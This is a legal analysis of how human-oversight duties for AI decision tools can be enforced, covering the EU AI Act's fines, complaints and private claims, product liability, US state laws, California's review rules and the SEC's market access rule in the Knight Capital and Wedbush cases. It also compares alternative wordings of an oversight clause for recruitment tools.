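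In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and doing too little about their tendency to over-trust the automation. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was at fault and not merely a scapegoat, but nobody else faced a criminal penalty, even though investigators had found Uber's testing badly run.

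The AI Act does not rule out something similar on a smaller scale. It does not stop the chain from disciplining its recruiter or give her an express right to refuse to oversee a tool under impossible conditions. Article 26(2) should help her indirectly. If the chain dismissed her for missing errors at 18 seconds a file, she could reply that the workload probably breached the Act. The chain would also take a risk by blaming her in front of a regulator, because arguing that she was incompetent comes close to admitting that it appointed an incompetent overseer.

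National law determines the rest. German labour courts, for example, limit how much employees must pay their employers for careless mistakes at work. Doctors are more exposed to liability than recruiters, because they owe their patients a professional duty of care whether or not an AI system advises them.

A court service that buys software to suggest decisions is the deployer, and it may ask the judges who use the software to oversee it. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines the skills, motivations and biases that judges would bring to reviewing each output and deciding whether to follow it. Banks finds the task too big for these judges alone and proposes a different way to involve them.

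That conclusion is plausible. A judge has more authority to disagree with a machine than almost any employee, but she sees only her own cases, so she could easily miss a pattern across hundreds of others. It is also difficult to hold her to account for her oversight, because Article 74 bars market surveillance from interfering with courts acting in their judicial capacity. An authority could therefore object that the court service had not trained its judges, but not that a particular judge had followed the software too readily.

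### Fines and complaints

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act. They can demand documents, order a company to correct a system, and take the system off the market. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the relevant articles, lists the provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The list includes Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their systems meet the design requirements, and Article 26, but not Article 14. An authority would therefore fine the software firm through Article 16 and the chain directly under Article 26.

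For most companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, so a supermarket chain with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For small and medium-sized companies, and since the 2026 amendments for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower figure. A software firm with a turnover of €8 million could be fined no more than €240,000, even if it had sold a badly designed tool to fifty employers. Read literally, the rule sets a maximum of zero for a start-up that has not yet earned anything, so an authority would have to rely on other measures, such as ordering the company to withdraw the product.

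These are only maximums. The authority must consider how many people the breach affected, how much harm they suffered, what the company did to reduce it, whether the company reported the problem itself, and how responsible the company was, given the measures it took. That last factor is the natural one to use when both sides contributed to a failure. Each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a state employment agency might have the same duties as the supermarket but face no fine for breaching them.

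More than one authority may be involved. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over many systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, but it does not supervise the customers who use those systems. If the chain bought a hiring agent from the company that built the agent's model, the AI Office would examine the design and a national authority would examine the rota. Article 75 requires the authorities to cooperate, but each could reasonably suspect that the main cause lay in the part the other was examining.

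The applicant can complain. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's overview, notes that companies as well as individuals have this right and need no specific interest to use it, so a trade union or a rival software firm could also complain. The AI Office has its own complaint form, and complaints about systems outside its remit go to national authorities, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

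The right to complain under Article 85 is weak. Authorities must take complaints into account, but the article does not expressly require them to investigate each one or report back. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can go to court if the data protection authority has not told them within three months how their complaint is progressing.

A national equality body may be more useful to the applicant because it could get records that he cannot demand himself. Under Article 77, as the European Union amended it in 2026, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for documents they need, and the authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary.

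For some years, a transitional rule may mean that nobody can be fined. If a system was on the market before the high-risk rules started to apply, they cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the 2026 recitals, one unit lawfully on the market in time is enough for the exemption. If the software firm sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version. The exemption covers operators generally, so the chain can apparently use that version without owing the duties in Article 26. Most AI tools change often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but companies and authorities will probably argue about which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

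### Can the applicant sue under Articles 14 and 26?

The applicant would probably prefer compensation to a fine, which goes to the state, but the Act does not provide for compensation. The Court of Justice has sometimes let people sue over breaches of EU rules that do not mention private claims, though its judgments are inconsistent.

The most encouraging case for a private claimant is that of Muñoz, a Spanish grower who sold a grape variety called Superior Seedless in Britain. A competitor sold the same variety under other names, contrary to EU quality rules. Muñoz complained several times to the British inspectorate, which did nothing, and then sued. The High Court agreed that the competitor had broken the rules but held that a grower could not bring a civil claim over it.

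In *Case C-253/00* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a trader could sue a competitor for breaching EU labelling rules for grapes. It reasoned that EU regulations by their nature give individuals rights that national courts must protect, and that lawsuits between traders would supplement the work of the authorities and discourage practices that are "often difficult to detect". Both reasons could apply to the AI Act, which is also a regulation, because a recruiter who approves everything unread is at least as hard to detect as a trader who mislabels fruit.

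But Muñoz was a competitor enforcing rules meant to secure fair competition, and it sought an order to stop the sales, not damages. The closest equivalent under the AI Act would be a software firm that had spent heavily on good oversight tools suing a cheaper rival that had not. The applicant's interest is different, and he would have to argue that the duties exist to protect him.

In Mercedes-Benz Group (C-100/21), a German car buyer sought compensation because his diesel Mercedes had software that reduced its emission controls in cold weather. The emissions rules protect the environment, so Mercedes could argue that they gave him no personal rights. The Court of Justice's *The purchaser of a vehicle equipped with an unlawful defeat device...* (2023), a press release on the judgment, explains why that argument failed. EU law also required the manufacturer to give each buyer a certificate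 confirming that the car complied with the rules. The certificate created a direct link between manufacturer and buyer, so Member States had to provide a right to compensation.

Part of this reasoning helps the applicant. Like the AI Act, the car legislation did not mention compensation. It required Member States to set penalties that were "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", the same words used in Article 99(1). A company therefore cannot win simply by pointing out that the Act provides for fines but has no damages clause.

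The direct link is harder to find under the AI Act. The software firm must draw up a declaration that its system complies, but it keeps this for the authorities and does not give it to applicants. The chain, which bought the tool, is the closest match to the car buyer. The applicant has a closer legal relationship with the chain than with the software firm. Under Article 26(11), the chain must tell him that it is using a high-risk system on him, and under Article 86 he may ask it to explain the system's role in the decision. He could argue that these duties connect him to the chain much as the certificate connected the buyer to Mercedes. The chain would answer that the legislature gave him only a right to information and an explanation.

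If he has a claim, a certificate or an official approval would probably not defeat it. In the Court of Justice's *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), Volkswagen argued that it could not have avoided its mistake about whether the software was lawful, because the German authority would have confirmed its view of the law if asked. The judges held that neither an actual nor a hypothetical approval released the manufacturer from its duty to compensate buyers. The software firm has an even weaker excuse, because providers of recruitment tools generally assess their own compliance and no authority approves the product first.

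In Peter Paul (C-222/02, 2004), by contrast, the Court of Justice ruled against depositors who had lost their savings when a German bank collapsed and who blamed the German supervisor for acting too late. EU banking directives listed the protection of depositors among their aims, but the court held that this did not give depositors a right to have the supervisor act, or to claim damages under the directives if it failed to. German law could treat banking supervision as a duty owed only to the public, as long as depositors received the limited compensation that a separate directive guaranteed.

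The ruling would be a serious obstacle if the applicant sued a market surveillance authority for ignoring his complaint. It is less of an obstacle to a claim against the chain, because the depositors sued a public supervisor, not the business that caused their loss. Still, it shows that he cannot rely only on the words "fundamental rights" in Article 14(2), because a provision can be meant to protect people without giving each of them a claim.

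In Schmitt, the breast implant case, the Court of Justice took a position between these. It held that the certifier had a duty to act on warning signs and that its role was to protect the patients who would receive the implants. But it left the conditions for liability to national law, subject to the principles of equivalence and effectiveness. Under these principles, national rules must treat claims based on EU law no worse than similar domestic claims and must not make them excessively difficult. Germany's Civil Code, for example, gives a claim to anyone harmed by the breach of a statute "intended to protect another person", provided the defendant was at fault.

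The Court will probably let national courts award damages for a breach of Article 26, as it did in Schmitt, because nothing in the Act forbids this. It is much less certain that the Court will require them to, as it did in Mercedes-Benz. A claim against the software firm looks weaker, since the applicant has no dealings with the firm. He would still have to show that proper oversight would have made a difference to him. If he was 900th in line for 60 jobs, a careful recruiter would probably have rejected him too.

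### Claims under other laws

Recital 170 of the EU AI Act states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people whom AI systems harm. Defendants can cite this to argue that the legislature saw no need for new claims, while the applicant can cite it to argue that the Act was never meant to narrow the existing ones.

The applicant's best existing claims are for discrimination and for breaches of the GDPR, which expressly provides for compensation, including for non-material harm such as distress. EU discrimination law makes the employer disprove discrimination once the applicant has shown facts from which a court may presume it. In Meister (C-415/10, 2012), an engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview wanted to know whom it had hired. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that the company's refusal to disclose any of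 it could count against the company. A chain that refuses to reveal anything about its ranking tool or its recruiter's checks could face the same inference. The applicant would not need a right to sue under Article 26 in a discrimination claim, because poor oversight would be part of his evidence that the chain let a discriminatory tool operate.

Consumers can also benefit from representative actions, in which an approved body sues on behalf of many people. The AI Act is on the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce this way, which suggests that lawmakers expected at least some private enforcement. But such an action can secure compensation only where EU or national law already provides for it, and a person applying for a job may not count as a consumer. It would therefore suit people whom a bank refused a loan using a credit-scoring system better than people who applied for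 warehouse jobs.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member States have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

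Suppose an AI system proposes insulin doses for a doctor to approve. A warning about abnormal blood values appears only if she scrolls down. She approves an excessive dose, and the patient falls into a coma. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

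The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Article 14 seems to be such a requirement, at least as far as it protects health and safety. Its test would then matter in an ordinary compensation claim, although Article 14 does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

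The directive also sensibly prevents the manufacturer from reducing what it owes the patient by showing that a third party, such as an understaffed hospital, contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law, but the patient does not have to wait for that dispute to be resolved. The hospital cannot be liable under the directive unless it has effectively become the manufacturer, for instance by substantially modifying the system.

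The directive would do little for the rejected warehouse applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property other than the product itself, and the loss of data not used professionally. Its recitals state that purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability. He could use the directive only if the rejection gave him a medically recognised illness, and he would also have to show that the defect caused it.

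The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more cases. It dealt with claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. A design that did not allow effective oversight under Article 14 was one of the breaches that could have triggered the presumption against a provider. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer discrimination or financial loss therefore have to prove fault and causation under ordinary national rules, with whatever help those rules offer.

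### Enforcement in the United States

American states often leave enforcement of their AI laws to public officials. Texas gives its attorney general exclusive power to enforce the state's AI statute, as did Colorado's 2024 law, which the state has since replaced. In California, the privacy agency and the attorney general enforce the rules on automated decisions. The underlying privacy statute lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches and bars them from basing claims under other laws on its other provisions. Illinois instead added AI to its civil rights law, so a worker who suffers discrimination through an employer's AI system can file a charge with the state and later go to court. Private claimants can also rely on older laws and contracts, as the patients suing Cigna are doing. A rejected applicant in Texas could report the supermarket to the attorney general under the AI statute,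 but to claim damages he would have to sue under employment discrimination law.

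## Which wording makes an oversight duty enforceable?

Much of the uncertainty about Article 14 comes from its wording, and a legislature could write a clearer duty. Some existing provisions already give courts more specific requirements to apply, each of a different kind. One clause in the AI Act forbids action until two people have checked, California's privacy rules define what a human reviewer must do, and a US rule for stockbrokers specifies who must control the safeguards.

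### Two people before anyone acts

Article 14(5), as published by the European Commission, requires the oversight measures for remote biometric identification to ensure that the deployer does not act on a match or base a decision on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" the match.

Suppose the supermarket chain installs cameras at the entrance that look for known shoplifters, in a country whose law allows this. The system flags a customer, and a guard glances at the screen and makes her leave. An authority could prove the failure by showing that the system produced a match, the guard acted on it, and nobody else had confirmed it. It would not need an expert on automation bias, and it would not matter whether the match was correct.

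The clause regulates the oversight measures and does not directly forbid the chain to act. The provider is responsible if it supplied the system without a two-person measure, while the chain is responsible mainly through its duty to follow the instructions. "The deployer shall not act" would have been clearer. "Competence" and "authority" are also as open to interpretation here as in Article 26(2), and two guards could each click "confirm" within a second. An applicant could argue that "verified" requires each guard to compare the faces, and that "separately" prevents the second from relying on the first one's click. But under recital 73, the person operating the system can be one of the two, and automatic log entries for both checks can be enough.

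The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An understaffed police force cannot exempt itself, because the exception depends on what the law provides. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the Act's most precise oversight clause may not apply where mistakes are especially serious. The rest of Article 14 still applies, and Article 26(10) bars the police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from recorded footage.

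### Knowledge, analysis and authority in California

California's privacy regulations impose duties for automated decisions from 1 January 2027, but these duties do not cover tools used with human involvement as the regulations define it. Under the definition, quoted in Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know "how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision". She must also "review and analyze" the output and "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision", and have "the authority to make or change the decision" based on that analysis.

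The Californian definition requires a reviewer to carry out an analysis as well as have knowledge and authority. Article 14 does not require analysis. A recruiter who understands the scores and has the authority to change them, but approves each one unread, would fail the Californian definition. It is harder to say how much analysis is enough. An applicant would argue that nobody can analyse a score and a job application in 18 seconds, and the chain would reply that noticing a missing forklift licence takes five. The words "any other information" have no stated limit, so a court would probably restrict them to information that the recruiter could reasonably obtain.

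If the chain's review fails the definition, the regulations apply to the tool, and the chain breaks the law only if it has not provided what they require, such as a notice to applicants. This gives employers a reason to improve their reviews. Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, a law firm's guide, suggests that employers consider adding adequate human review to avoid the rules. Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies* warns that nominal review will not be enough.

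An earlier draft from the CPPA, the state's privacy agency, would have left less room for this because it also covered tools whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision, such as a score that the reviewer mainly relies on. Under that wording, a careful recruiter who gave the ranking heavy weight would still have been using a regulated tool. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency narrowed the definition to make the rules simpler for businesses "at this time", and that it may return to the question.

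Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that limiting the scope of the regulations cut businesses' ten-year costs from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Those figures cover the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, so they do not show how much the change to human involvement saved.

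California has since used a different verb, "corroborate", for dismissals. Under Senate Bill 947, employers may not discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system, and if they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate its output, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). Dent's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* (2026) reports that the state has enacted the bill. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) states that the law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and that the reviewer must verify the decision independently with information from outside the system.

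Suppose a tool at the chain's warehouse recommends dismissing a worker for slow picking. A manager who only rereads the tool's figures has not used outside information, but one who checks the maintenance log has, and may discover that the worker's scanner was broken for two weeks. A court can test this requirement fairly easily by asking what the manager looked at. However, "corroborate" is a slightly unfortunate choice because it means to find support for a claim. An employer might argue that the manager only had to look for evidence supporting the tool's recommendation.

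### "Direct and exclusive control"

The US market access rule covers brokers that send orders straight to stock exchanges or let customers do so under the brokers' names. Brokers must have controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to limit the risks, for example by blocking orders above a preset financial limit. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, also requires brokers to keep those controls under their "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

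The first enforcement case followed a trading failure at the brokerage Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to seven of the eight servers that routed Knight's orders but missed the eighth, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. That program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so when 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept buying and selling for about 45 minutes. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

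Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool raised no alerts and relied entirely on people to notice problems. It also did not display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop an order. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. While the orders continued, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old program too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

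The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. But the SEC's order found no breach of the "direct and exclusive control" clause. The SEC relied on other parts of the rule, because Knight's controls could not stop the orders, its reviews were inadequate and its written description of the controls was incomplete. As far as the order shows, no outsider was setting Knight's limits, and a firm can have the control that the clause requires but use it badly.

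The control clause did matter in a case against another brokerage, Wedbush Securities. About 50 customer firms traded an average of 10 billion shares a month through Wedbush, mostly on platforms it did not own. The SEC's order (2014) found that customers could change the risk settings on those platforms, and sometimes did so without Wedbush's knowledge. Wedbush had collected emails from many of the platform providers stating that it had direct and exclusive control, but it had no contract with them and no physical means of stopping customers from changing the settings. It admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million, according to the SEC's press release (2014).

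A similar clause for the ranking tool would clearly forbid the software firm from updating it without the chain's approval. That would make most software that runs on a supplier's servers unlawful for recruitment, which may be more than a legislature wants. The clause also would not prohibit the recruiter's 18-second review, because the chain could have exclusive control of the tool even if nobody read its rankings.

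### What a court could do with each choice

The table pairs looser wording with tighter wording on the same point. A law named in brackets is the source of the wording or arrangement.

| Drafting choice | Looser | Tighter | What the tighter version lets a court do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | "Subject to human oversight" | "The employer shall" | Examine one party's conduct |
| Capacity or act | People "can" effectively oversee (Article 14(1)) | The reviewer must "review and analyze" (California) | Count an unread file against the employer |
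| Effort or result | Controls "reasonably designed" to prevent errors (market access rule) | "No action or decision" without two confirmations (Article 14(5)) | Find a breach from one missing confirmation |
| Power over the outcome | "Supervise", and nothing more | "Authority to make or change the decision" (California) | Disregard a reviewer who can only comment |
| Timing | Review on request, after the decision (Colorado) | Review before the decision takes effect | Reject a late check as a defence |
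| Records | Logs of events relevant to risk (Article 12) | A record of who reviewed which file, and why | Treat a missing record as a breach in itself |
| Burden of proof | Silence | "The employer must show" | Decide against the employer if the evidence is missing |
| Who may sue | Silence, or public authorities only | An express claim for the person affected | Hear the case without having to infer a right |

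A duty to keep records can be easy to enforce because the regulator may not have to prove that a breach was intentional or caused harm. Knight's written description of its controls left out one of its trading desks until July 2012, almost a year after the deadline. The SEC could treat the incomplete description as a violation without showing that it had caused the crash. It also found a violation in the chief executive's annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply when it should have stated that the controls did comply, even though the drafting error was unintentional and the chief executive had not noticed it.

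The burden of proof matters most where records are poor, because an applicant who bears it may have to show what happened inside the chain's office. The last row of the table affects every other choice, because even a precisely worded duty achieves little if only an authority can enforce it and that authority has no time for the case.

### Four versions of one clause

Suppose a legislature is choosing among these versions of a clause on recruitment tools:

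- **"Subject to":** "Automated ranking of job applicants shall be subject to human oversight."
- **"Able to":** "The employer shall ensure that a competent person is able to oversee the tool effectively and to override any rejection."
- **"Reasonable steps":** "The employer shall take reasonable steps to ensure that a competent person reviews each rejection before the applicant receives it."
- **"No rejection":** "No rejection takes effect unless a competent person with authority to change it has examined the application and recorded the reason. The employer must prove that this happened, and the applicant may claim compensation if it did not."

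The chain's recruiter spends an average of 18 seconds on each file during her Christmas shift, and a rejected applicant complains. No court has interpreted any of these clauses, so the outcomes below are predictions.

Her oversight would probably satisfy the "subject to" version. The chain would point out that every rejection appeared on her screen and that she overrode three of them, which is oversight in the ordinary sense of the word. An American judge might well accept that without asking more. The Court of Justice would be more likely to ask whether such oversight achieves anything, but it would hesitate to support a fine under a clause that does not specify who must oversee the system.

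Under the "able to" version, the best evidence is the rota, because the chain gave her so many files that she could spend longer on one only by rushing another. The Court of Justice would probably accept that effective oversight requires enough time, in which case the chain would likely be in breach. An American court might require only that she understood the tool and had a working override button. The chain would have a stronger case in either court if she had had a week for the files and chosen to finish in six hours, because she would then have been able to oversee the tool but had not done so.

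The "reasonable steps" version makes the chain responsible for that choice, at least if it never checked how she worked. A sensible employer required to have every rejection reviewed would notice an average review time of 18 seconds and ask about it. The chain could still win by showing that most applicants plainly lacked a required licence, that it had set a minimum review time for the rest, and that a manager checked samples. The applicant would have to prove that these steps were inadequate, mostly from documents the chain holds. He would probably win if the chain had taken no such steps, but the outcome would be uncertain if it had taken some.

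Under the "no rejection" version, the court would look at the applicant's file, so the reviewer's average time hardly matters. If the log shows that she spent five seconds on the application and the recorded reason is that he lacked a licence the job required, the rejection stands. If it shows 18 seconds and the reason is "low score", she probably read the score and not the application. If there is no record at all, the chain loses, and nobody has to run an experiment or calculate an error rate.

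The chain could still avoid this version by never rejecting anyone and leaving applicants without an answer until the jobs are gone. The clause should therefore define rejection to include filling the vacancy without considering the applicant. It should also specify what happens when a rejection has no effect but sixty other people already have the jobs. This version offers compensation, but a court would have to decide how much to award for an unread application that a careful recruiter would have rejected anyway.

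### The case against precision

Precisely worded duties encourage perfunctory compliance. A recruiter who has to record a reason for each of 1,200 rejections will want a drop-down menu, and by the end of the shift she may be choosing "insufficient experience" without looking at the application. A court could examine whether she had actually reviewed the applications, but it would then need the same evidence about attention and error rates that the precise wording was meant to make unnecessary.

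Firms can also treat a vaguely worded duty as a box-ticking exercise. The market access rule required controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk, and Knight first assessed its compliance largely by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Wedbush's procedures included a checklist for customers to demonstrate their risk settings, but customers could change those settings the next day.

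A second reviewer adds less protection when both people make the same mistakes. Suppose each guard at the supermarket entrance wrongly accepts one false match in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in 25. But if the same lookalikes fool both of them, the rate stays close to one in five. Each may also take less care because the other is checking. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the server Knight missed, but anyone who looks can see that a server lacks the new code, while two people can look at a blurred face and agree on the wrong name. A legislature could reduce the problem by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second, or by requiring outside information, as SB 947 does.

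Fixed rules also become outdated, as the British definition of an embryo in Quintavalle did when cloning was developed. A rule about rejections fits software that ranks applications, but it fits poorly when an AI agent searches for candidates and decides whom to contact, because the people it passes over never applied and so are never rejected. The phrase "effectively overseen" covers both systems without amendment.

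Mandatory review also takes time. If the law required two minutes per file, the recruiter's six-hour shift would become 40 hours of work. The chain might hire more recruiters, but it might also close applications after the first 200, which would shut out anyone who tried to apply later.

The most serious objection is that a compulsory check can make decisions worse. Suppose a tool makes eight mistakes in 400 recommendations. A reviewer corrects four of them but also wrongly reverses 2% of the 392 good recommendations, which adds about eight new mistakes. The total rises from eight to about 12. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI outperformed the person. As AI systems improve,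 they will outperform the reviewer in more cases.

Review has purposes besides improving average accuracy. Twelve scattered errors may be preferable to eight that all affect women, and a person may notice something about an applicant that the system did not use. But the experiments weaken the assumption that requiring more checks can only improve a law. They support the Article 14(5) approach mainly where decisions are few, mistakes are serious, and people are good at spotting them, so a blanket rule for 1,200 warehouse applications is harder to defend.

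### Making an open standard workable

Supporters of open wording can reply that a statute does not have to supply all the detail. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff turned the abstract phrase "direct and exclusive control" into something an inspector can check. The broker must be able to monitor the controls directly, and only the broker may be able to adjust them in real time. It may use another company's technology if it keeps that control, but it may not rely only on the supplier's assurances.

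The same guidance accounts for the speed of machines by requiring automated checks before a trade if any electronic system takes part in executing the order. Manual checks can be enough if people handle the order entirely by hand. A regulator could draw a similar distinction for fast AI agents under Article 14 without changing the Act.

Guidance lacks the force of law. The SEC's staff stated that their answers were not rules and that the SEC had neither approved nor disapproved them, and the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act will not bind the Court of Justice. Guidance also does not guarantee compliance. FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers, continues to report on the subject, and its *Market Access Rule* still describes firms that lose exclusive control by letting an exchange set financial limits for their orders without the firms' involvement.

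Technical standards can add other details, such as how to test whether overseers notice errors. Experts can also update a standard more easily than a legislature can amend an Act. But because harmonised standards under the AI Act mostly concern the product, whether the chain's rota complies would still depend on the words "necessary support".

Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors could fill part of that gap without requiring a drop-down menu or a fixed review time. But the pass mark would be hard to choose. It isn't obvious how many wrongful rejections a recruiter should catch, and a figure suited to warehouse hiring would not suit an insulin pump.

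The brokers' rule offers a way around this. The SEC's staff expect each broker to set its own financial limit and to be prepared to show why it chose that figure, how the limit really restricts its exposure, and how it checks that the figure is still suitable. An oversight law could likewise require the chain to set a maximum workload and a minimum catch rate before it uses the tool, justify both, and test them regularly. If the chain had promised that its recruiters would catch at least 30 of 40 planted errors and they caught six, a court would not have to decide what "effectively" means in the abstract. The chain might pick an easy target, but it would have to defend it in court.

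All of this takes time. The SEC's staff published their answers in April 2014, more than three years after the SEC adopted the rule and 20 months after Knight lost $460 million.
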